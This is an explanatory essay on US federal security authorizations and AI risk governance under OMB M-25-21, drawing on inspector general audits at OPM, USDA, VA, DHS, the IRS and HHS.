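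## Security sign-offs in US agencies, from the 2015 OPM breach to AI systems

US federal agencies offer something a little closer to that test. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside each agency, check the security sign-offs on government computer systems every year, so their audits cover systems that were never hacked as well as those that were. The auditors mostly grade controls and paperwork, though, so they are better at showing whether officials followed the procedure than whether following it made anyone safer.

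### The authorization procedure

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, requires every federal information system to have a valid authorization to operate (ATO). NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes how to get one.

The agency first categorizes the system by how much harm would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered that information, or if the system stopped working. It rates each harm as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating becomes the system's category. Each category has a baseline list of security controls, such as encryption or a login that needs a smart card as well as a password. The agency adjusts the list to fit the system, puts the controls in place, and has an assessor test whether they work.

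Some controls will fail testing, and the agency records these weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with the steps, resources and dates for fixing each one. It does not have to fix them before the system goes live. A senior manager called the authorizing official reads the security plan, the test results and this plan of action, then either refuses permission or signs a memo to let the system run and accept the remaining risk. The official can also attach conditions or require certain repairs first. After that, the agency monitors the system. Authorizations traditionally lasted three years.

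Staff can do the preparatory work, but NIST does not let the authorizing official delegate the decision itself. The official is meant to be someone who runs the work the system supports or controls its budget. Such a person can weigh the risk against the benefit. They can also pay for a repair or turn the system off, which a junior security specialist could not do, even one who understood the weaknesses better. Signing also makes the official answerable for harm to people outside the agency, since NIST's wording covers risk to individuals, other organizations and "the Nation".

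An official who depends on the system to get work done has a reason to find its risks acceptable, as did the NASA managers who controlled both the Shuttle's schedule and its waivers. As a safeguard, NIST says the assessor should be independent, so that the official at least reads an honest account of the weaknesses.

### OPM: eleven systems without a valid signature

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. Its files include background investigations of people who need security clearances. In November 2014, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* reported that 21 of OPM's 47 major systems had been due for authorization that year, and that 11 of these had missed the deadline and were still running. According to the audit, two of the 11 were support systems that hosted over 65% of the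 systems OPM operated itself. Two more belonged to the office responsible for background investigations, and one belonged partly to the inspector general.

The offices that owned the systems had started the authorization work too late, set aside too little money for contractors or ignored OPM's templates. The inspector general thought a deeper cause was that owners faced no consequences when their authorizations ran out. He recommended adding a requirement for valid authorizations to the owners' performance standards, and advised OPM's director to consider shutting down systems that had no valid authorization.

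Management responded to the second recommendation by saying that staff would keep authorizations current and ensure "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". It also denied that the lapses were a material weakness, the auditors' term for a severe failure of control. OPM shut down none of the eleven systems, according to Esser's *OPM* (2015), testimony to a House committee by the official who ran the audits.

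Turning off the two support systems would have shut down most of OPM's other systems too, so hardly any director would have imposed the rule's harshest penalty. The performance standards were more practical because they would have put pressure on the system owners without stopping anyone's work.

Intruders had already copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014, and they took 4.2 million personnel records in December, according to Krebs on Security's (2016) account of the House investigation. The stolen data also included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. At a hearing in June 2015, a congressman told OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, that she had ignored advice to shut the systems down. PBS's *Officials say security lapses left system open hackers* reports that she later acknowledged the hackers were already inside when she received that advice. A shutdown in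 November 2014 would have come too late to protect the background files. It could have stopped the December theft only if the personnel records were stored on one of the eleven systems or could be reached through one.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the Republican majority's staff, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from the inspector general. Its detailed finding was more careful. According to FedSmith's *New report details the extent of damage done by OPM data breaches* (2016), the report found that basic controls and quicker use of security tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft". The staff counted the lapsed authorizations as failures of basic security and blamed them on culture and leadership, according to Biometric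 Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

Esser's testimony suggests that signatures would not have been enough. OMB had required smart-card logins on all federal systems by the start of fiscal year 2012, in October 2011. Three years later, none of OPM's 47 major applications required them, including the 36 with valid authorizations. Because authorizations ran on a three-year cycle, officials must have signed for practically all of those 36 after the deadline. They had accepted the risk of running without smart-card logins, knowingly or not, and doing so did not lead OPM to add the control.

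The missing authorizations were more useful after the breach. Because the rule was simple, Congress could point to a countable failure that the agency's leaders had known about for months. Archuleta resigned in July 2015, and Donna Seymour, the chief information officer, retired the following February. They left after a huge theft and hostile hearings, so the authorization records can have been only a small part of the pressure on them.

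### The authorization sprint

OPM's next steps show how an agency can bring its paperwork up to date without learning much about its systems. FedScoop's *Audit* recounts that in April 2015 Seymour extended every authorization that had expired or would expire before October 2016. She reasoned that OPM was about to move to two new data centers and modernize its applications, and that every system would then need a new authorization anyway. This was a sensible reason for a short delay, but OPM later scrapped the project, and many of the systems stayed where they were.

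The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for 2015 found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. Edwards's *Inspector General* (2016) reported that 18 still lacked one in November 2016. By then OPM had begun an "authorization sprint", which it first planned to finish in 30 days.

| When | OPM systems without a valid authorization | OPM's policy |
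|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2014 | 11 | Renew every three years |
| Fiscal year 2015 | Up to 23 | Extend all expired authorizations |
| November 2016 | 18 | Authorization sprint |
| June 2017 | None on paper | Fill gaps in the sprint's files |

The zero in the last row is the table's least reassuring figure. In its *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017), the OPM Office of the Inspector General examined the sprint's 28 files and looked most closely at OPM's main network, which many other systems relied on for their own security.

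The outside firm that tested the network had seven days to assess 334 controls. It worked from a security plan about a year out of date and accepted some interview statements without evidence because it had no time to collect any. Even so, it found that 202 of the controls, or 60%, were unsatisfied or only partly satisfied. When the auditors asked for the list of unfixed weaknesses, OPM could not produce one. It later sent a list with 15 of the firm's 66 findings.

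Across all 28 files, 51 of the 336 documents the auditors expected were missing or out of date. A senior official had signed for every system and accepted all its risks, but the inspector general concluded that the gaps had kept these officials from making a "reasonably informed risk-based decision". This was a different failure from the one in 2014, and an outsider who checked only for signatures would have missed it.

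OPM disputed part of this. Its new chief information officer, Dave DeVries, said the auditors had not used all the available documents, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017). The agency also said that its network had been changing during the tests and that some of the omitted software belonged to other systems with their own assessments. The auditors accepted the point about software in principle but replied that the testers had also skipped security tools and data centers that no other assessment covered. The auditors were still missing the 51 documents after OPM sent several more batches.

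During the sprint, in September 2016, the official who signed for the main network knew of problems with the package and approved the network for one year instead of three. The change was modest, but it was one of the few signs in these audits that an official had read a file and changed a decision because of it.

### Overdue repairs at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The list of weaknesses lets an agency run a system now and repair it later, so the procedure works only if someone makes the repairs. In 2014, most of OPM's systems had repairs on their lists that were more than 120 days overdue.

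NASA's inspector general found the same habit at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and runs many of NASA's robotic spacecraft. In April 2018, JPL discovered that an intruder, undetected for nearly a year, had used an outside partner's account to steal about 500 megabytes of data from a major mission system. The inspector general reported in June 2019 that JPL had left some tickets for known security problems unresolved for more than 180 days.

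An overdue repair has the same effect as a waiver, because the system keeps running without the safeguard. But one person must request a waiver and another must approve it. When a repair misses its deadline, the agency accepts the risk for longer than anyone signed for, without adding a new name to the record.

The intruder got in through a small computer that someone had attached to JPL's network without permission, not through the problems in the overdue tickets. The intruder could then move around because JPL had not properly separated the parts of the network that partners could reach. JPL's inventory of its devices was incomplete, as was OPM's list of servers and databases in 2014, and officials cannot accept the risk of equipment that their agency doesn't know it has.

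### AI at the Department of Agriculture

AI tools can spread through an agency faster than servers do, and most of those at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had not gone through the authorization procedure. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 inspection report from the department's Office of Inspector General, found that 73 of the 82 AI uses the department listed as in operation had started without an authorization and were missing from the database where USDA keeps its security files. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so seven, or about 9% of the total, had both an authorization and the documents to support it.

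USDA's own regulation has required an authorization before any system goes into operation since August 2014, so officials had had time to absorb the rule.

The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact AI, which needs extra safeguards under OMB's memorandum M-25-21. They asked for evidence that the department had checked whether these uses were high-impact, and found that the chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the reviews. The department had therefore missed the check where it mattered most, but because the inspectors chose uses that looked risky, the result does not show how often USDA skipped it across all 82.

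The stated cause was that USDA "prioritized AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls", which doesn't identify who made that choice. Authorization memos would have named the person who accepted the risk for each of the 73 uses. Without them, the department had taken on a risk that no particular person had accepted in writing, as Uber had before the Tempe crash.

The inspectors counted uses of AI rather than computer systems, so some of the 73 may have been features inside larger products that did have an authorization. The total of 82 is also uncertain because the inspectors could not verify that the 2024 inventory it came from was complete. USDA compiled that inventory by asking the owners of AI tools to report them once a year. The inspectors warned that the tools "could be vulnerable" but did not describe an actual breach.

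USDA agreed with all four recommendations and gave a date for each remedy:

| Remedy | Planned date |
|---|---|
| A checklist for technology purchases, which the chief AI officer must approve or deny | June 30, 2026 |
| A standard impact assessment for every AI use, backed by a department-wide regulation | September 30, 2026 |
| A review of existing technology policies, with changes where necessary | December 31, 2026 |
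| A process for reviewing new and already authorized systems that add AI | December 31, 2026 |

The purchasing checklist looks the most promising, because a buyer needs an answer before spending money and the chief AI officer can refuse. The impact assessment covers every use, but it can be completed after launch as easily as before. None of the four plans specifies what will happen to the 73 uses in the meantime, and USDA did not offer to suspend any of them.

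### A signature that outlasted its signer

Even a properly completed authorization can end up without a person responsible for it. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Information Technology Security Controls* (2026), published in June, examined FOIAXpress, a cloud service OPM uses to handle the public's requests for government records. The findings were largely favorable. The security plan was complete, OPM had kept its list of weaknesses current, and all 23 controls the auditors tested were working.

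The memo was the exception. The authorizing official who signed it in September 2022 had since left the agency, as had the system's owner. That official had personally accepted several risks. NIST's framework says that a new authorizing official should review the file and, if the risk is acceptable, sign a new memo that formally transfers responsibility. OPM's database named the new official, but that person had not signed a new memo. OPM told the auditors in April 2026 that it had acted on the finding.

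The current official's missing signature matters if something goes wrong, though it may look like a clerical matter while the controls are in good order. An investigator would find on file only the name of the former official, who can no longer order a repair or turn the system off. The current official could truthfully say that somebody else accepted the risk.

### How AI gets into a system that already has approval

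USDA's last remedy addresses changes made to a system after it has been authorized. An authorization covers a system with a defined boundary, as it stood when the official signed. Suppose an agency authorizes a cloud service for storing and searching letters from the public, and a year later the vendor adds a button that summarizes each letter and suggests a reply. The agency has bought nothing new, so even a stricter purchasing checklist would not catch the change. Staff might not think of the button as a new system, and nobody would report it in an annual survey until months later.

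The security category would probably stay the same too, because it depends on the harm from leaked, altered or unavailable information, and the service still holds the same letters. NIST expects an agency to review the system after a significant change, but someone has to notice the change and judge it significant. Often only the vendor would notice. For FOIAXpress, the cloud provider alone is responsible for 158 of the 197 controls that apply. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) found that OPM's monitoring policies had no instructions for tracking changes to cloud systems.

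Even a prompt security review might miss the main risk. An assessor could confirm that the letters stay encrypted and that only authorized staff can open them, yet miss that the new feature leaves out the most important sentence in a letter. The ATO was designed to keep intruders out and services running, so an official who signs a security memo has not necessarily considered whether an AI tool's output is good enough to act on.

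### Continuous authorization

Many agencies are replacing the three-year renewal with continuous authorization, which federal documents call "ongoing authorization". The official signs once, and the authorization stays valid as long as regular monitoring shows the risk is still within the agency's tolerance. OMB had allowed this by 2014. FOIAXpress runs under such an authorization.

The case for replacing three-year reviews with frequent automated checks is strong in theory, and AI makes it stronger. Under a three-year cycle, a change made at a random time waits 18 months on average for the next full review. A vendor that replaces its AI model twice a year would release about six versions between sign-offs. Fixed deadlines also encourage rushes like OPM's in 2016, when staff assembled files to meet a date. With frequent automated checks, an official could learn of a new weakness within days,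 and agencies could spend the money on repairs instead of paperwork.

Monitoring has to start from a sound record of what the system contains and which controls it has. OPM accepted this in 2017, when it agreed that each system needed a full, current authorization before continuous monitoring could replace renewals. The monitoring tools must also cover the whole system. In 2014, OPM staff had told the auditors that they scanned every server monthly, but some scans were failing because the software lacked the right login details, and other servers were not being scanned.

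By 2025 OPM's monitoring had found more than 740 controls that were not fully satisfied across 35 systems, but the agency had only 208 open plans for fixing weaknesses. One plan can cover several controls, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The auditors nevertheless concluded that OPM had not consistently documented the risks it found. OPM replied that it now tracked only significant findings, to save paperwork and staff time. That could be good prioritization, but it requires someone to decide which findings are insignificant. Unless that person records the reasons, OPM has accepted a risk without documenting the decision.

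Routine monitoring also often lacks independence, because the people who run a system do it themselves. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) raised this problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where independent assessors could examine only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorization in a year. The department objected that NIST does not require an independent test of every control and allows agencies to focus on the greatest risks. The auditors agreed that NIST allows this, but said they had seen no evidence that the independent team was focusing its work this way.

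The FOIAXpress memo illustrates the objection most relevant to accountability. Under the old cycle, the memo would have expired in September 2025, and whoever held the post then would have had to read the file and sign. Continuous authorization removed that expiry date. Monitoring continued, and the auditors judged it adequate, but it did not prompt anyone to replace the signature.

On this evidence, agencies should monitor continuously and still make officials sign at intervals. An ongoing authorization could end a set number of days after its signer leaves, after a vendor adds an AI feature, or when the count of unmet controls exceeds a limit the official agreed to in advance. The expiry would also have to be enforced, since OPM let eleven authorizations run out in 2014 and carried on as before. A milder penalty than shutdown would be easier to enforce, such as barring the system from adding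 features or users until an official signs.

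## Waivers and "not high-impact" findings for AI in US agencies

Since April 2025, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 has required US agencies to approve high-impact uses of AI based on their effects on people, separately from the security authorization. An agency that wants to run a tool without meeting the extra requirements for high-impact AI can seek a waiver from its chief AI officer or issue a written finding, which OMB calls a determination, that the use is not high-impact.

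### The rules in M-25-21

A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects either a person's rights, health, safety, job or access to services, or assets such as critical infrastructure. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. Having a human check the output does not by itself stop a use from being high-impact.

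Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real use and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the tool for harm, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. It must also offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public send feedback. OMB calls these seven duties the minimum risk management practices.

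The impact assessment includes a risk acceptance record. The agency describes the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, the possible effects of using it and of not using it, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and their comments go to the person accepting the risk, who must sign. This covers most of what a full record needs, but OMB does not ask for an estimate of the residual risk, so an official can sign without stating how often the tool is likely to be wrong.

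Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum, to document that they had put the practices in place. They had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

### Waivers and determinations compared

A chief AI officer may waive a practice only if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The first ground would cover a safeguard that is itself dangerous, such as requiring a human to approve an emergency shutdown that has to happen within a second. Unfinished paperwork alone meets neither ground. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also allowed waivers, but M-25-21 explicitly requires agencies to publicly disclose them, according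 to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

A determination needs much less work:

| | Waiver | Determination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lifts one or more named practices | None of the seven practices applies |
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Basis | A risk assessment specific to the system and its context | A written finding that the use does not meet the definition |
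| Renewal | The chief AI officer certifies it every year | No fixed date, though the chief AI officer can reverse it |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with the supporting evidence | On request |
| Public summary | Required, with the justification | Required, with the justification, but OMB's reporting instructions omit it |

The last row reflects a gap between two OMB documents. M-25-21 directs agencies to publish a summary of each determination and each waiver, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives a publication procedure and deadline only for waivers. Agencies' inventories, the public lists of how they use AI, have a menu for marking whether each use is high-impact but no field for the reason, though some agencies gave reasons anyway.

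The inventories also contain little information about accepted risks. Agencies fill in nine fields on safeguards for each fully deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether an impact assessment exists, and one is a checklist. Only the field on potential impacts takes free text. No field is for the name of the person who accepted the risk, so the public can learn that an assessment is complete without learning who signed it or what they accepted.

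When a chief AI officer grants a waiver, the agency admits that a safeguard applies and that it has chosen to do without it. An official who finds that a tool is not high-impact claims that the safeguards never applied, so nobody has to accept any risk. If that claim is wrong, the agency is running a high-impact tool with no obligation to test or monitor it, and no risk owner has signed to accept the risk.

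### The personnel agency's model text

OPM, the federal personnel agency, gave other agencies template wording for both waivers and "not high-impact" findings in August 2026. Its director wrote in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that agencies might be losing efficiency and quality by not using AI in hiring. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring decisions is high-impact, so agencies that took this advice would often have to follow the seven required practices, obtain a waiver, or find that the use was not high-impact.

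Kupor's workaround relies on the words "principal basis". If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision, because the official's own judgment justifies it. The memo applies this test to seven common uses, from drafting job announcements to scoring and ranking candidates. In all seven, OPM believes the output is typically not a principal basis if certain conditions hold.

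The memo's conditions are strict. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what officials do. When AI screens résumés, the official must look at the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without that review, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. It must do the same if the AI recommends rejecting a candidate and the official's recorded reason merely restates the AI's.

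These conditions limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a job attracts 600 applications and each takes five minutes to read properly, or 50 hours in total. An official who certifies all 600 in four hours has spent an average of 24 seconds on each, enough to read a summary but not an application. An agency that adopts AI to hire faster will be tempted to certify this way, and its determination would then be false by OPM's test. The problem would quickly show up in a log of how long officials keep each file open.

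The model determination has a space for the specific facts of the workflow, and a closing line under which the agency will revisit the finding if the tool or workflow changes materially, or if tests or audits show that the human review is not working as described. The example offered for the first space is "the independent review, evaluation, and adoption steps", which an official in a hurry could paste in unchanged. The result would read something like this:

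> A qualified specialist independently reviews, evaluates and adopts all AI-assisted work product. The output is therefore not a principal basis for any decision.

That text would suit any AI tool in any personnel office. A useful answer to the same prompt would contain facts that an auditor could check (the figures are invented):

> Specialists open the full application before the AI's summary appears, and the system logs the time of each. In September we gave them 40 applications with deliberately wrong summaries, and they caught 34. We will repeat the test every six months and treat this use as high-impact if they catch fewer than 30.

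The template does not rule out the first version. For résumé screening, Kupor asks agencies to establish accuracy through sampling, but officials may have stopped reading the files even if the tool is accurate. An agency needs to test the officials' independence because the determination depends on it.

The model waiver is more demanding than M-25-21 in two respects. It has spaces for the compensating controls that remain in place and for the waiver's scope and duration, and it commits the agency to reassess the waiver after any material change and at least once a year. But the template does not call for evidence that the compensating controls work, or for an estimate of the remaining risk. It suggests human review and certification, sampling and audit logs, and performance monitoring as controls, and an official could leave that wording in the waiver without checking that the controls exist.

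Kupor tells agencies to prepare waivers and "not high-impact" determinations separately because they serve different purposes. This is sound advice, since an official who combined them would be arguing both that the rules do not apply and that the agency needs an exception to them. But both templates rely on human review, the waiver as a compensating control and the determination as the reason no safeguards are required. An agency with a credible review process would therefore have little reason to request a waiver for one practice when the same facts could exempt it from all seven.

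Template language is probably useful, because officials may write less without prompts to answer. OPM offers the template for convenience and does not require it. Its effect will depend on whether chief AI officers send back submissions that merely copy it. The template came too late to influence the inventories that agencies published in April and July 2026.

### What agencies did at the deadline

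The order to stop noncompliant uses had some effect. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies had done by mid-April 2026. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) moved four high-impact uses from deployed to retired or pre-deployment. If staff really stopped using these tools, OMB's deadline was more effective than OPM's rule on expired authorizations was in 2014, when OPM shut nothing down.

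Compliance elsewhere was patchy. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring was still being developed. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

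Waivers were rare. Most inventories did not mention them, and the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use. It covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the inventory, the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. But the department had also labeled the tool not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver, so at least one of the two entries was unnecessary or wrong. The clearest public example of a waiver therefore does not show how an agency justifies running a high-impact tool without a safeguard.

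Energy also changed the labels on two deployed tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for an AI records management system. These changes exempted all three from the minimum practices.

### Homeland Security's July inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment. It posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The main changes to labels and deployment status appear in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026):

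| Use | Change | What DHS published with it |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | High-impact to not high-impact | No reason, and earlier safeguard entries erased |
| Consular Consolidated Database (immigration service) | High-impact to not high-impact | A written reason |
| Answer Engine (airport security agency) | Raised to high-impact | No reason, but details of safeguards |
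| License Plate Capture and Analysis (immigration enforcement) | Deployed to pilot | No reason, and safeguard entries removed |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (immigration enforcement) | Pre-deployment to deployed | The vendor, the risks and the safeguards |

The first entry drew the harshest criticism. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the border agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". OMB requires the safeguard fields only for deployed high-impact uses, so whoever changed the label may have cleared the fields simply because they no longer applied. Either way, the public lost the same information. If the safeguards are still in place, leaving the entries up would not hurt the agency.

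DHS at least explained its decision on the consular database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It said that the tool works as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is disputable because the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and an officer may treat a face match as much stronger evidence than an ordinary search result. DHS could test its explanation by sampling its files to see how often officers refuse a visa after a match without finding other evidence.

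The upgrade of the label for Answer Engine, an airport screening tool, is the best sign that DHS was reviewing its labels in both directions. But the department marked an appeal process as "not applicable" for the tool, although Bowman thought its use could lead to someone missing a flight or being detained.

DHS exempted the license plate tool from the minimum practices in a different way, by reclassifying it as a pilot. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, and the previous inventory listed all its safeguards as "in-progress". DHS published no reason for the change, which affects only the paperwork if immigration officers are still using the tool as before.

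DHS also retired some tools, including two it had labeled high-impact. Its immigration enforcement agency had used one of them, the Hurricane Score, since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their case was pending. The same agency had deployed the other, an AI résumé screener, only in January 2026. DHS may have retired them because of the new rules, because they worked badly or for some unrelated reason, but OMB's deadline was supposed to force decisions like these. A month later, OPM advised agencies that résumé screening is typically not high-impact if officials read the applications themselves.

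### Chatbots at Veterans Affairs

VA looks like the most diligent agency in the April inventories, but two of its most widely available AI tools were not classified as high-impact. It had labeled 59% of its AI uses high-impact in 2025, and it filled in all nine safeguard fields for the 90 high-impact uses that were deployed, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams.

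VA staff are allowed to use the general-purpose chatbots VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat with patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians used them. VA had no way to measure this use, so the inspectors looked at an internal app where staff shared prompts (instructions to a chatbot). Of the app's 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing patients' care and 6 for other purposes. This sample shows that staff used the chatbots for clinical work but not how often, because people who share prompts may not be typical users and each prompt counts once, however often it was used.

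VA already had a tool for one of these jobs, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. VA labeled it high-impact, so it needed testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. A doctor who pasted a transcript of the same visit into VA GPT could get a similar draft without any of those safeguards.

VA's leaders told VA OIG that the chatbots were like search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the output. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can be wrong. It cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant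 clinical information. VA OIG had no such figures for VA's chatbots, because VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or their output.

OMB's memorandum partly supported the leaders' position. In it, OMB urges agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers and let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level, and one leader cited that guidance to the inspectors. However, OMB defines high-impact AI by its use, and a general chatbot has thousands of uses, so a single label for the whole tool will be too strict for emails or too lax for medical records. Requiring an impact assessment for every prompt would be absurd, but VA could have labeled clinical notes and summaries as high-impact uses of the chatbots, which would have covered 73 of the 79 clinical prompts.

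The inspectors learned the leaders' reasons in interviews, and their report does not cite a written finding that the chatbots were not high-impact. With a written finding on file, someone could have compared the stated use with the shared prompts months earlier. The inspectors' account of their own use of Copilot Chat is a fair model for such a finding, because it explains in a few sentences what the tool did and who checked it. They used tested prompts to review transcripts and other evidence, checked the output against the sources, and did not use AI as the principal basis for their decisions.

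It is unclear whether the chatbots harmed anyone. The inspectors found no mention of AI in VA's system for reporting errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records a chatbot had helped to write. A wrong dose caused by a chatbot's summary would probably be recorded as an ordinary medication error.

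VA OIG recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chatbots are permissible, evaluate whether they need the safeguards that apply to Ambient AI Scribe, and add AI to its patient safety monitoring. VA agreed in principle to the first recommendation and agreed to the other two. It promised guidance that would cover testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline. VA did not say whether it would label the chatbots' clinical uses high-impact, and it did not offer to suspend those uses in the meantime.

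The inspectors got a quicker response to a warning they published in January 2026. VA's AI leaders had put the chatbots into use without coordinating with the department's patient safety center. After the warning, they gave the center a seat on the committee that assesses AI, which made it more likely that someone with relevant expertise would object to the next tool.

### Missing test records at the IRS

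The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) kept the high-impact label on some of its uses but fell behind on the required work. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Of the five uses the auditors examined, one had documents describing how staff had tested it, and the other four had no testing documents.

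IRS managers said that staff had checked the quality of the data for these tools. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but had not made it a priority. The managers may well be right about the checks, but an official asked to accept the risk of one of the four tools would have had to take their word for it, without being able to see which data staff tested, what they found or what they left out. A sample of five is also too small to support an estimate for the whole agency.

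The auditors recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed, and said it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses already in operation "as of November 2026", seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply or stop. The IRS should have switched off in April any use that still had no completed assessment in September, unless the use had a waiver. By continuing to run such uses, the IRS accepted the risk of missing the deadline. The promised date for the assessments was the closest thing on record to an acceptance of that risk.

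Outsiders would struggle to notice such a lapse. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses of AI, 65 of them either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office. When an agency withholds a use from the public, OMB requires it to disclose only how many practices it has waived, so an agency that issued no waiver has nothing to disclose.

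### Whether strict waiver rules encourage relabeling

Agencies changed labels more often than they issued visible waivers, and OMB's rules may be part of the reason. In March 2026, an official whose agency relied on a tool that had never had an independent review would have had two options. A waiver required a senior signature, one of two narrow grounds, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public explanation, while a determination that the tool was not high-impact required a memo to the chief AI officer. If the official could plausibly argue that the tool only informed decisions, the determination was quicker and attracted less attention. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology suspects that some agencies reason this way, and said that the health department and DHS appeared to be using "principal basis" as a workaround.

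The opposing view is that the early labels were overcautious and that correcting them is good management. Agencies first sorted their AI under the 2024 memorandum, before anyone had much experience with the categories, and the safest choice for a nervous official was to apply the label. The Copilot tools at Oak Ridge are plausible examples. If laboratory staff use them to draft emails and summarize meetings, an appeal process makes no sense, and the time spent on an impact assessment would be better spent on a tool that affects people's benefits or liberty.

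Both accounts predict that most label changes will be downward and that many will come close to the deadline, since a deadline prompts honest officials to review their labels and evasive ones to change them. Counting the changes therefore cannot show which account is right. It would help to know whether the use itself changed and whether the agency kept its safeguards after changing the label.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children released from its care. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* compares two inventory entries for AI that processes these forms. The 2024 entry describes a tool that would recommend which forms to handle first, and HHS labeled it safety-impacting, a forerunner of the high-impact label. The 2025 entry, which has a different title, describes a tool that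 extracts data and checks whether forms are complete. HHS presumed this tool was high-impact and then determined it was not.

If HHS removed the ranking function, the determination may be correct, and the rule would have made the children safer because software can no longer rank an urgent report too low. If HHS changed only the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards. The published reason is that the tool is "narrowly focused" on extracting data and is not a principal basis for decisions, which is consistent with either possibility.

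HHS's figures also suggest that determinations may be a small part of the problem. HHS labeled only 2 of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, about 0.4%, compared with 23% at DHS and 36% at the Justice Department. It determined that 13 others, though presumed high-impact, were not. If all 13 determinations were wrong, the share would rise only to about 3%. The rest of the gap must come from real differences in how the departments use AI, or from uses that HHS never presumed to be high-impact. For example, one planned tool would make "the first cut at scoring" essays by applicants for nursing scholarships, and HHS did not list it as presumed high-impact.

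M-25-21 requires a written finding only for uses in the presumed high-impact categories, so leaving a use out of those categories is easier than determining that it is not high-impact. The use then escapes the safeguards without anyone having to explain why. USDA's missing reviews of eight uses that looked high-impact could have the same result.

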